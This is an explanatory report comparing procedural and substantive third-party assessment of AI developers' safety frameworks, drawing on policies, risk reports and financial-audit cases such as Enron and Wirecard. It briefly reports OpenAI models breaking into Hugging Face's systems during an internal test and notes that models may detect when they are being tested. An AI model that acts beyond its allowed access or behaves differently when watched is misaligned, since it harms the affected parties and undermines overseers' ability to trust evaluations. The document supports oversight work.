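# Third-party assessment of AI safety frameworks: checking procedures and judging the substance of evaluations

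## Safety frameworks, safety evaluations and the people who assess them

In a third-party assessment of an AI safety framework, people outside an AI company examine how it handles the severe risks of its most capable models. Many of the companies that train such models, known as developers, have published a policy that explains how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a test finds one. An assessor can check whether the developer did what it promised. An assessor can also judge whether the tests were sound and whether the results support the developer's view that the risk is acceptable. These two assessments need different evidence and skills, and a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

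### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. At about the same time, the British government recommended the idea as "responsible capability scaling", which its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes as a developer setting its risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific measures for each.

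On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each had agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies undertake to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they will stay below them, and to give named roles and enough resources to the work. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing can bring its risk below the threshold.

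The eighth paragraph matters most for outside assessment. Under it, each company is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no outsiders. But the paragraph rightly separates adequacy from adherence, since a company can fully adhere to a poor framework.

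The commitments were voluntary and compliance was patchy. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had proposed such policies in 2023. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

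### What a framework contains

Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) groups what a framework should contain into four categories. A developer should identify the risks, decide how much risk it will accept and how to measure it, choose ways to reduce it, and assign responsibility for decisions and verification. METR used a finer breakdown of nine elements and counted how many of the twelve published frameworks contained each one.

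| Element | Frameworks containing it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| Accountability, through internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
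| Full elicitation of capabilities during evaluations | 7 |

Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters, which is why nearly every framework mentions them. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Their coverage of other risks varies considerably. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Cohere's is mostly about malware, insecure code and discriminatory output.

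A threshold sets out what a developer must do if a model is found to have a certain level of capability. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first it had placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

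Developers rely largely on safety evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Researchers usually give the model a set of questions or tasks and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, others how it tends to behave, and others how well its safeguards hold. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed when it can reason at length or when testers keep the best of many tries. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is, yet five of the twelve frameworks contained no commitment on elicitation.

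Frameworks also specify who makes decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

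However, a framework can mix binding commitments with recommendations and goals. Anthropic's current version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its accompanying safety roadmap sets public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Anyone checking compliance has to identify which statements are binding in the relevant version, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. A developer may also have several documents in force. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

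### System cards and risk reports

A framework describes what a developer will do with models in general, while a system card covers one model. The developer issues the card when it releases the model and summarizes the evaluation results in it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that system cards often reveal little about how the developer reached its results.

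A risk report sets out why a developer thinks the risks of its models are acceptable. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each release, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. The report has to connect the evidence about capabilities with how harm might occur and the safeguards in place, give an overall level of risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists limitations, including that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes.

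An outsider can dispute an argument in this form claim by claim, though the developer still writes the argument and supplies the evidence. GovAI welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted that they largely rely on self-reporting.

### Who does the assessing

A developer's own staff are the first to review a model. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Internal reviewers can see almost everything, but they work for the organisation whose decisions they review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and point to its poor record in other industries. Safety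 frameworks often leave out internal audit, a review function that stands apart from the teams it examines. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for it in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

Other assessors come from outside at the developer's invitation, often for a fee. They can see confidential material, on terms that the developer strongly influences. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR pointed out that Accenture also had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

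An assessor can have ties to AI companies other than payment. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic cannot prevent this, though it can ask METR to redact information in a few categories agreed beforehand.

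Assessors with no tie to the developer don't need anyone's permission, but they have less access. Stelling and colleagues worked from the published frameworks, and they caution that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessment also relies on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a bad result.

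Government institutes have public authority, but that has not always given them access to models. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

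News coverage tends to call all of these people auditors. The word fits best when an assessor follows a formal audit standard or works under an audit law, because readers can then look up what the assessor had to do. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) found no standard for what a rigorous audit of the most capable AI models involves.

That gap became pressing in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test, and by August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Demand for outside checks also grew because of new audit laws and a White House accord in which six companies pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

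### Procedure and substance

A procedural assessment checks whether a developer has documented and followed the processes it is required to have. The assessor needs criteria to judge against and often takes them from the framework itself. The evidence consists mostly of records such as test logs, approvals and minutes. A substantive assessment examines whether the evaluations are sound, whether the safeguards work, and whether the conclusions about risk are justified. The assessor may have to rerun tests, attack the safeguards or scrutinize the developer's reasoning, and needs to know the subject, such as virology or network security.

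Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its policy found both procedural and substantive shortcomings, which are listed in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, so the results may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, so missing the deadline may have produced better evidence. It judged the risk minimal in every instance and extended the evaluation interval to six months.

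Anthropic now plans separate outside reviews of procedure and substance. About once a year it will commission a third party to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, a review that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Other reviewers are to judge the reasoning in its risk reports and publish any disagreements. This second review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report both covers models past the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version cannot judge its conclusions.

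Some failures call for both procedural and substantive assessment. The August 2026 risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons content had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A procedural assessor would treat such a filter as a control, a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, and would check its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked in practice over the whole period. Judging how much danger the gap created requires a substantive assessment, and Anthropic revised its own judgment from the previous February for the worse.

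The fictional developer Larkfield illustrates how much checking procedures can differ from judging the substance of an evaluation. Larkfield released eight models in a year. In its framework, it promises a biology evaluation before each release, stronger safeguards if the model succeeds in 20% or more of its attempts, and sign-off by a named officer. The latest model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, or 10%, so the framework did not require stronger safeguards, and the officer signed off on the release.

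An assessor checking procedure for that release finds an evaluation, a result below the threshold and a signature in the file. The file is complete, and Larkfield kept its promises. But the file doesn't settle whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The testers may have used plain prompts, while a determined user would try for weeks with better tools. The tasks may have left out the steps that stop amateurs. Twenty attempts is a small sample, and another twenty might have given a different result. The assessor also can't tell from the file why the threshold is 20% rather than 5%, or whether the officer who signed asked about any of this.

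Conversely, if the evaluation had been excellent but the officer had forgotten to sign, Larkfield would have broken its framework without making the model any more dangerous.

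## Choosing what the assessment is to establish

Larkfield's file would satisfy an assessor hired to check the signature, but it would be much less useful to one hired to find out whether the model is dangerous. Whoever commissions an assessment therefore has to decide what it should establish before choosing an assessor, because that decision determines the evidence, skills and time the work will need.

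### Five questions

The table lists five questions an assessor can answer about a developer, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. The last column gives a conclusion that readers might wrongly draw from a favourable answer to each.

| Question | Evidence needed | Expertise needed | What a favourable answer does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the framework contain the right promises? | The published text, analyses of how harm could occur, practice in other hazardous industries | Risk management, knowledge of the threats | That the developer keeps its promises |
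| 2. Do written procedures exist? | Internal policies, test plans, job descriptions, approval forms | Auditing or quality management | That staff use the procedures |
| 3. Did staff follow them? | Dated test logs, approvals, minutes, system records, interviews | Audit sampling, and enough technical knowledge to read the logs | That the tests could have detected a dangerous model |
| 4. Are the evaluations sound and the results as claimed? | Test tasks, prompts, raw outputs, scoring rules, usually access to the model | Evaluation design, statistics, and the subject of the test, such as virology | That the remaining risk is low enough to accept |
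| 5. Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The whole risk argument, covering capabilities, safeguards, likely attackers and benefits | All of the above, and judgment about how much risk is tolerable | That no harm will follow |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a simpler distinction between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews, similar to the one in the Seoul commitments. The finer division is useful because an adequacy review covers both the framework and how the company implements it, so it could mean anything from reading a policy to judging how dangerous a particular model is.

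The difficulty in assessing a published framework is deciding what it should promise. Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was well designed, so a developer could earn credit for a threshold it had set too high to catch a dangerous model. A developer may also break a good promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

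An assessor needs to see inside the company to find out whether it has written procedures. Certification is one established way to check. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page cites an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. The certificate is useful evidence that the company has organised this work, but it isn't evidence about biological weapons, because the standard covers AI governance in general and sets no threshold for that danger.

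Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, set procedures that an assessor can check staff followed by using dates and compute figures. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or if six months' worth of improvements in elicitation and further training had built up. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that new safeguards were good enough, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

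For the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Records alone cannot settle that question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology instead. Only someone who knows both biology and test design can tell which it measures. Interpreting the results also takes statistics. Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards when a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, but a model with that true success rate would succeed in two or fewer of 20 attempts about one time in five.

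Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it, because one gives more weight to its benefits. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often define limits with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable conditions. In those cases, an assessor has to bring a standard from elsewhere and should say where it came from.

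### Anthropic's promise of a procedural review

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already called for a roughly annual outside review of the company's main procedural commitments, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic expected to revise the list of commitments under review, since nobody had reviewed such a policy this way before, and it planned to run similar reviews internally and more often. G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, has also committed to outside compliance reviews.

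The clause does not list the main commitments, specify who selects the reviewer or require the findings to be published. Anthropic's later rules for outside review of its risk reports do require a public written report. Under a footnote elsewhere in version 2.2, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next update. In those cases, a reviewer who applied the policy as written would be measuring the company against its own executives' interpretation.

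There is no public sign that the review has taken place. Anthropic's log of policy changes runs to 26 May 2026, slightly more than a year after version 2.2 took effect, and has no entry about one. Anthropic itself conducted the October 2024 review that found the late evaluations. It may have since commissioned an outside review and kept the result private, as the clause would allow. But outsiders can't currently tell whether it did that or missed the review, even though the commitment is meant to let somebody check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

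When Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it kept the commitment and still limited the review to procedure. It dropped the remark that such a review was new, but that doesn't show that one had happened in the meantime. It also made internal review a separate commitment. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has the same clause.

The list of things a reviewer could check changed more. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to publish its risk reports on schedule, share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, and update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance. A reviewer can verify each of these fairly easily, though none has much to do with whether the evaluations are any good. The reviewer also has to check each action against the version in force at the time. Before July, the policy required Anthropic to share the unredacted report with all staff who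 had regular clearance. Sharing it with only 200 of them would have broken the policy in June but complied with it in August.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

Developers tend to describe outside assessment by what it adds to their own testing. In an account of its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

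In confirmation, the assessor examines work the developer has already done. The assessor may rerun important tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. This can expose scoring errors or show that small changes to a prompt alter the outcome. The assessor may instead review the design of the tests without running them, which costs less but misses faults that appear only when the tests are run. Both methods address whether the evaluations are sound and the results are as claimed. The forum also includes what it calls holistic review, in which the assessor traces the developer's reasoning from the test results to its conclusion about safety. This helps in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the assessor works from documents that describe how safeguards should work and may not see how they work in practice.

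In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's. METR, for example, uses its own tasks to measure how well a model works autonomously, and other testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might. This again addresses whether the evaluations are sound. It can also provide evidence about the remaining risk, which is higher if a safeguard fails under attack. A failure to break a safeguard is harder to interpret, because it depends on the testers' skill and attackers may find new methods after release.

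In supplementation, outsiders help the developer do its own testing. For example, biosecurity specialists might design an evaluation that the company lacks the knowledge to build. This work is valuable and produces evidence that an assessor might later examine, but it does not answer any of the five questions. The specialists who designed a test are also poorly placed to judge it independently.

None of the three functions includes checking whether the framework contains the right promises. The forum's account excludes regulatory compliance assessments and broader AI auditing, and it covers procedure only where an assessor confirms that evaluations match the developer's internal requirements. A developer could therefore commission all three kinds of work without any outsider checking that the right officer approved the release.

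### The case for checking procedure

Checking procedure gives readers a definite finding, because two competent assessors with the same records should agree on whether six months had passed since the last evaluation. But this only works where the framework is precise. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic described its definition of the evaluation interval as ambiguous. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without amending the policy, which one reading of the policy required. Two assessors could easily have disagreed about whether that was a breach.

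Reading approvals and logs also costs less than testing a model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that full replication takes substantial time and computing power. But the difference can be smaller than it looks. An assessor would have needed system data, not just the filter policy, to discover that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors. A substantive assessor can also save money by rerunning only the results that could change a decision.

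Checking procedures also exposes fewer secrets. An assessor can confirm that a biology evaluation took place without reading the questions, some of which might help someone planning an attack. The forum recommends that developers give assessors only the minimum information they need. This is sensible, but it is a better reason to set careful terms of access than to leave the tests unexamined. Developers already share sensitive material with substantive reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Procedural records need protection too, because the minutes of a meeting about a dangerous capability may describe the capability.

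A more serious argument is that evaluation science is too immature to support a verdict on substance, so an assessor who declares a model safe may be giving authority to a guess. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it dropped a fixed buffer between its current models and the thresholds because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that it relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. The forum adds that the lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

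This is a good reason for assessors to be modest, but it also weakens procedural assessment, because proof that staff ran the tests on time is worth less if the tests are unreliable. An assessor also doesn't need a mature science, or knowledge of the true level of risk, to find fault with an argument. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

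Supporters of procedural assessment can also point out that the developer's executives are responsible for the decision. If an outside assessor had to approve the risk, the executives could use that approval to deflect blame when something went wrong. This is a strong objection to giving assessors a vote on releases. It is a weaker objection to a reviewer who publishes disagreements and leaves the decision with the company, which is how Anthropic has set up the outside review of its risk reports.

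### The case for judging substance

The main reason to judge substance is that good files can accompany weak tests, as Larkfield's might. A defender of procedural assessment might answer that the framework should require good elicitation, so that an assessor can check for it. Anthropic tried something like this in an earlier version of its policy, which specified that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers, because specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

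An assessor can verify a figure such as 1% from the records, but has to know what attackers can do to verify that testers matched an attacker's effort. Precise rules are easier to check but go out of date sooner, which matters in a field that moves this fast.

Wide discretion creates a related problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise in that form, so a finding that it complied carries little information. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a stricter condition. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. A procedural assessor could confirm that they had approved the measures,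 but a security expert would need to judge whether the measures protected the model equally well.

Discretion also makes substantive assessment harder. Without an agreed standard, the assessor has to supply one, and the developer can dismiss an unwelcome finding as a difference of opinion. Fixing the framework is often the better remedy, and it would help both kinds of assessor.

Critics of procedural assessment also argue that companies will put their effort into whatever somebody checks. There is a little evidence for this from Anthropic, which reported that its three-month deadline had forced teams to favour frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. No outside assessor was checking that teams met the deadline, and one would presumably have added to the pressure. But this is one company's account, which it gave while explaining why it had relaxed the deadline.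 Substantive tests can have the same problem, because a developer that knows the assessor's tasks in advance can train its model on them. It is harder to prepare for tasks that assessors choose themselves and keep private.

A developer can also change the rule. According to Constantin, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic had explained the change as a way to track the threat more accurately, and it may be right. An assessor who checks only procedure would take the current threshold as given and have nothing to report. Somebody has to ask whether the new threshold is a good one, which is part of asking whether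 the framework contains the right promises.

### Dividing a limited budget

An assessment can combine the two approaches, as financial auditors routinely do when they test both procedures and results. Substantive work also depends on some procedural work. If Larkfield ran its biology evaluation on an earlier version of the model than the one it released, even an excellent analysis of the 20 attempts would describe the wrong model. It makes sense to check the records first, and for a company like Larkfield that takes little enough work to do for all eight releases.

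The budget for judging substance can then go where a mistake would matter most. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while a model near or past one might also need independent tests. This is reasonable, but the distance from the threshold is itself a test result. Larkfield's 10% can be treated as comfortably below 20% only if its testers made a serious effort to elicit what the model could do, so an assessor should check the elicitation before agreeing to a light review.

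## How financial auditors test controls and results

Published standards set out when financial auditors should check a company's procedures and when they should check its figures. Inspectors and investigators have documented many poor audits, so outsiders can see what happens when an auditor trusts a company's procedures or paperwork too much.

### Tests of controls and substantive procedures

Suppose a company's annual accounts show £40 million in the bank, and two managers must approve every payment over £10,000. A financial auditor can pick some of those payments and check whether both managers approved them, which is a test of controls. This test doesn't show that the £40 million exists. To establish that, the auditor asks the bank what the balance is, which is a substantive procedure.

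Both terms come from ISA 330, an international standard on how auditors should respond to the risks they identify. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues a national edition, *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)*. Under this standard, a test of controls evaluates how well controls worked in preventing, or detecting and correcting, material misstatements. A misstatement is an error or omission in the accounts, deliberate or not, and it is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on them. Substantive procedures look for the misstatements themselves. Some are tests of details, such as confirming a balance or inspecting an invoice. Others are analytical, such as comparing the recorded payroll with the number of staff multiplied by the average salary.

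An auditor who tests a control has to find out how it was applied during the period, how consistently, and by whom or what. Asking staff whether they follow it isn't enough. To rely on a control for the whole year, the auditor must test it across the whole year. The auditor can reuse evidence from earlier audits if the control hasn't changed, but must retest the control at least every third audit, or in every audit if it covers a significant risk.

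Under the standard, an auditor who finds a misstatement through substantive procedures must consider whether a control has failed. Finding no misstatements does not count as evidence that the controls work, because there may have been nothing for them to catch, such as when nobody tried to forge an invoice that year.

### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple formula to think about how much substantive testing they need:

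audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. *Summary of conforming amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from the Singapore accountancy institute ISCA, defines inherent risk as how susceptible an item is to a material misstatement before considering any controls. It defines control risk as the risk that the company's controls will not prevent the misstatement, or detect and correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss a misstatement. An auditor can only assess inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better tests.

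An auditor with a target audit risk of 5% might set inherent risk at 100%, assuming that a material misstatement would occur without controls. If control risk is 50%, detection risk can be at most 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%. The table gives the maximum detection risk for other levels of control risk.

| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Misstatements that substantive tests must catch |
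|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | None |

Good controls let the auditor do much less testing, but only if the auditor has assessed them correctly. Suppose the auditor puts control risk at 10% and therefore chooses tests that catch half of all misstatements, aiming for an audit risk of 5%. If control risk is really 50%, audit risk is 25%, five times the target. In practice, auditors often rate these risks as low, medium or high, which avoids false precision but makes such a mistake harder to see.

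Multiplying the risks also assumes that the auditor's tests and the company's controls fail independently. Fraud can make them fail together, because a manager who gets around the approval rule may also forge the invoice the auditor inspects. If that happened every time the control failed, detection risk in the 10% row would be 100% and audit risk would be 10%.

### The minimum of substantive testing in ISA 330

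Under paragraph 18 of ISA 330, an auditor must carry out at least some substantive procedures on all the material parts of the accounts, "irrespective of the assessed risks of material misstatement". Contrary to the last row of the table, an auditor therefore cannot skip substantive testing altogether, however much they trust a company's controls.

Auditors must do some substantive testing of every material category, such as revenue or cash, even when the controls look good and they think the inherent risk is low. They don't have to test every transaction, and an analytical procedure may be enough. Tests of details are compulsory only when the auditor relies entirely on substantive procedures to deal with a significant risk. Paragraph 19 requires the auditor to consider asking outsiders such as banks for confirmation, but not to ask in every case.

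The guidance on paragraph 18, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, explains that risk assessment depends on judgment and may miss some risks. Controls also have limits, most importantly that senior managers can override them.

Paragraph 18 may be removed under revisions that the IAASB (2026), the international board that writes the standard, published for consultation in August 2026. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a paper from the Australian standard-setter, explains that the board wants to remove the requirement because a revised companion standard has made risk assessment more robust. An auditor could then rely on tests of controls alone, but only if the inherent risk was not at the higher end, the risk was not significant, and the controls reduced it to an acceptably low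 level. The auditor would also have to evaluate at the end whether the evidence was sufficient. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text, which would take effect about 18 months after approval.

The proposal therefore only weakly supports assessing AI safety frameworks by procedure alone. It would still require auditors to do substantive work on severe risks, which are the risks these frameworks address.

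### Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts through partnerships it treated as independent. Under accounting practice at the time, a partnership could stay off Enron's balance sheet if, among other conditions, outside investors had supplied at least 3% of its capital and that money was at risk.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, examined one such partnership, Chewco, in 1997. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the information his auditors received showed about $11.4 million from an unrelated bank, enough to meet the 3% test. But $6.6 million from another partnership in which Enron had a stake had gone into reserve accounts to protect the bank against loss, so too little outside capital was at risk. Correcting the mistake cut Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by a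 total of about $400 million.

Andersen could have exposed the problem by asking the bank to confirm all the terms of its investment, including any collateral, and by tracing where the cash came from. Confirming the amount alone would not have helped, because the $11.4 million figure was correct. Berardino said Enron had not told Andersen about the reserve accounts, which is why an auditor needs to ask the bank.

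Enron also used a group of entities called the Raptors to offset losses on its investments. The Raptors depended largely on Enron's own shares to pay what they owed. In 2002, a committee of Enron's board found that the entities had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. The useful substantive test here was to calculate whether the Raptors could still pay if Enron's shares and its investments fell at the same time, which a bank letter could not have shown. Enron's board had required senior officers to review deals with related partnerships, but the committee found that these controls were inadequate and that executives had carried them out poorly.

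### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Wirecard had said the money was in bank accounts in Asia managed by a trustee, and its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years.

The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018, did not check directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held large amounts of the company's cash. EY accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead. Asking a bank for a confirmation letter is one of the most ordinary tests in auditing, and it would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier.

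An auditor seeking confirmation from a bank has to find the bank's contact details independently and receive the reply directly, or the company may be answering in the bank's place. By 2020, Wirecard claimed that the money was at two banks in the Philippines, and EY said it had received false confirmations during its audit for 2019. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were bogus.

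Another accounting firm, KPMG, had already carried out a special investigation. It reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the revenue Wirecard claimed to earn through partner companies, partly because the partners and the trustee had not cooperated. A few days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. This sounded reassuring, but the lack of evidence meant little because those who could have provided it had not cooperated.

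### Audits of internal control under section 404

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, separate from the opinion on the accounts. The opinion on controls is the closest equivalent in finance to a procedural assessment of an AI developer.

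The auditor must report any material weakness. Under the original definition, given in Ge and McVay (2005), this was a deficiency that created "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected. A weakness can therefore exist before any misstatement occurs, so a good control audit should give investors an early warning.

Companies' reports on their internal controls often fail to disclose existing weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined the control reports that accompanied the original accounts of companies that later had to restate them, where the misstatements could be linked to weak controls. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness at the time, and the proportion fell over the years studied. The others had reported that their controls were effective,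 and their auditors had agreed.

Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were large, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to disclose one if the auditor had put in more effort or had recently been replaced. These are correlations, but they suggest that weaknesses were missed partly because of incentives.

The 32.4% figure comes only from companies that eventually restated their accounts, so it can't show how often a control audit led a company to fix a weakness before it caused a misstatement. A weak control is also easier to recognise once somebody knows what went wrong. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

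Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, but 314 of those 525 later admitted that a weakness had existed. Of the companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, about 30% had reported one before restating, close to the earlier result.

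The same study found no evidence that regulators enforced the reporting rule. According to a summary from the American Accounting Association, penalties were more likely for restating companies that had previously reported weaknesses, even among cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. Investigators can use a company's admission of weak controls as evidence against it, so its managers may have good reason not to disclose them. An AI developer could face the same incentive if an assessor's finding of weak controls later counted against it but failing to disclose them did not.

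### How often auditors' own evidence falls short

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect auditors' work. Its inspectors read the files behind selected audits and report a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, if they believe the audit firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". The accounts may still be correct, just as a badly tested AI model may still be safe.

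PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found serious deficiencies in 23% of them, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The rate varied widely by type of firm.

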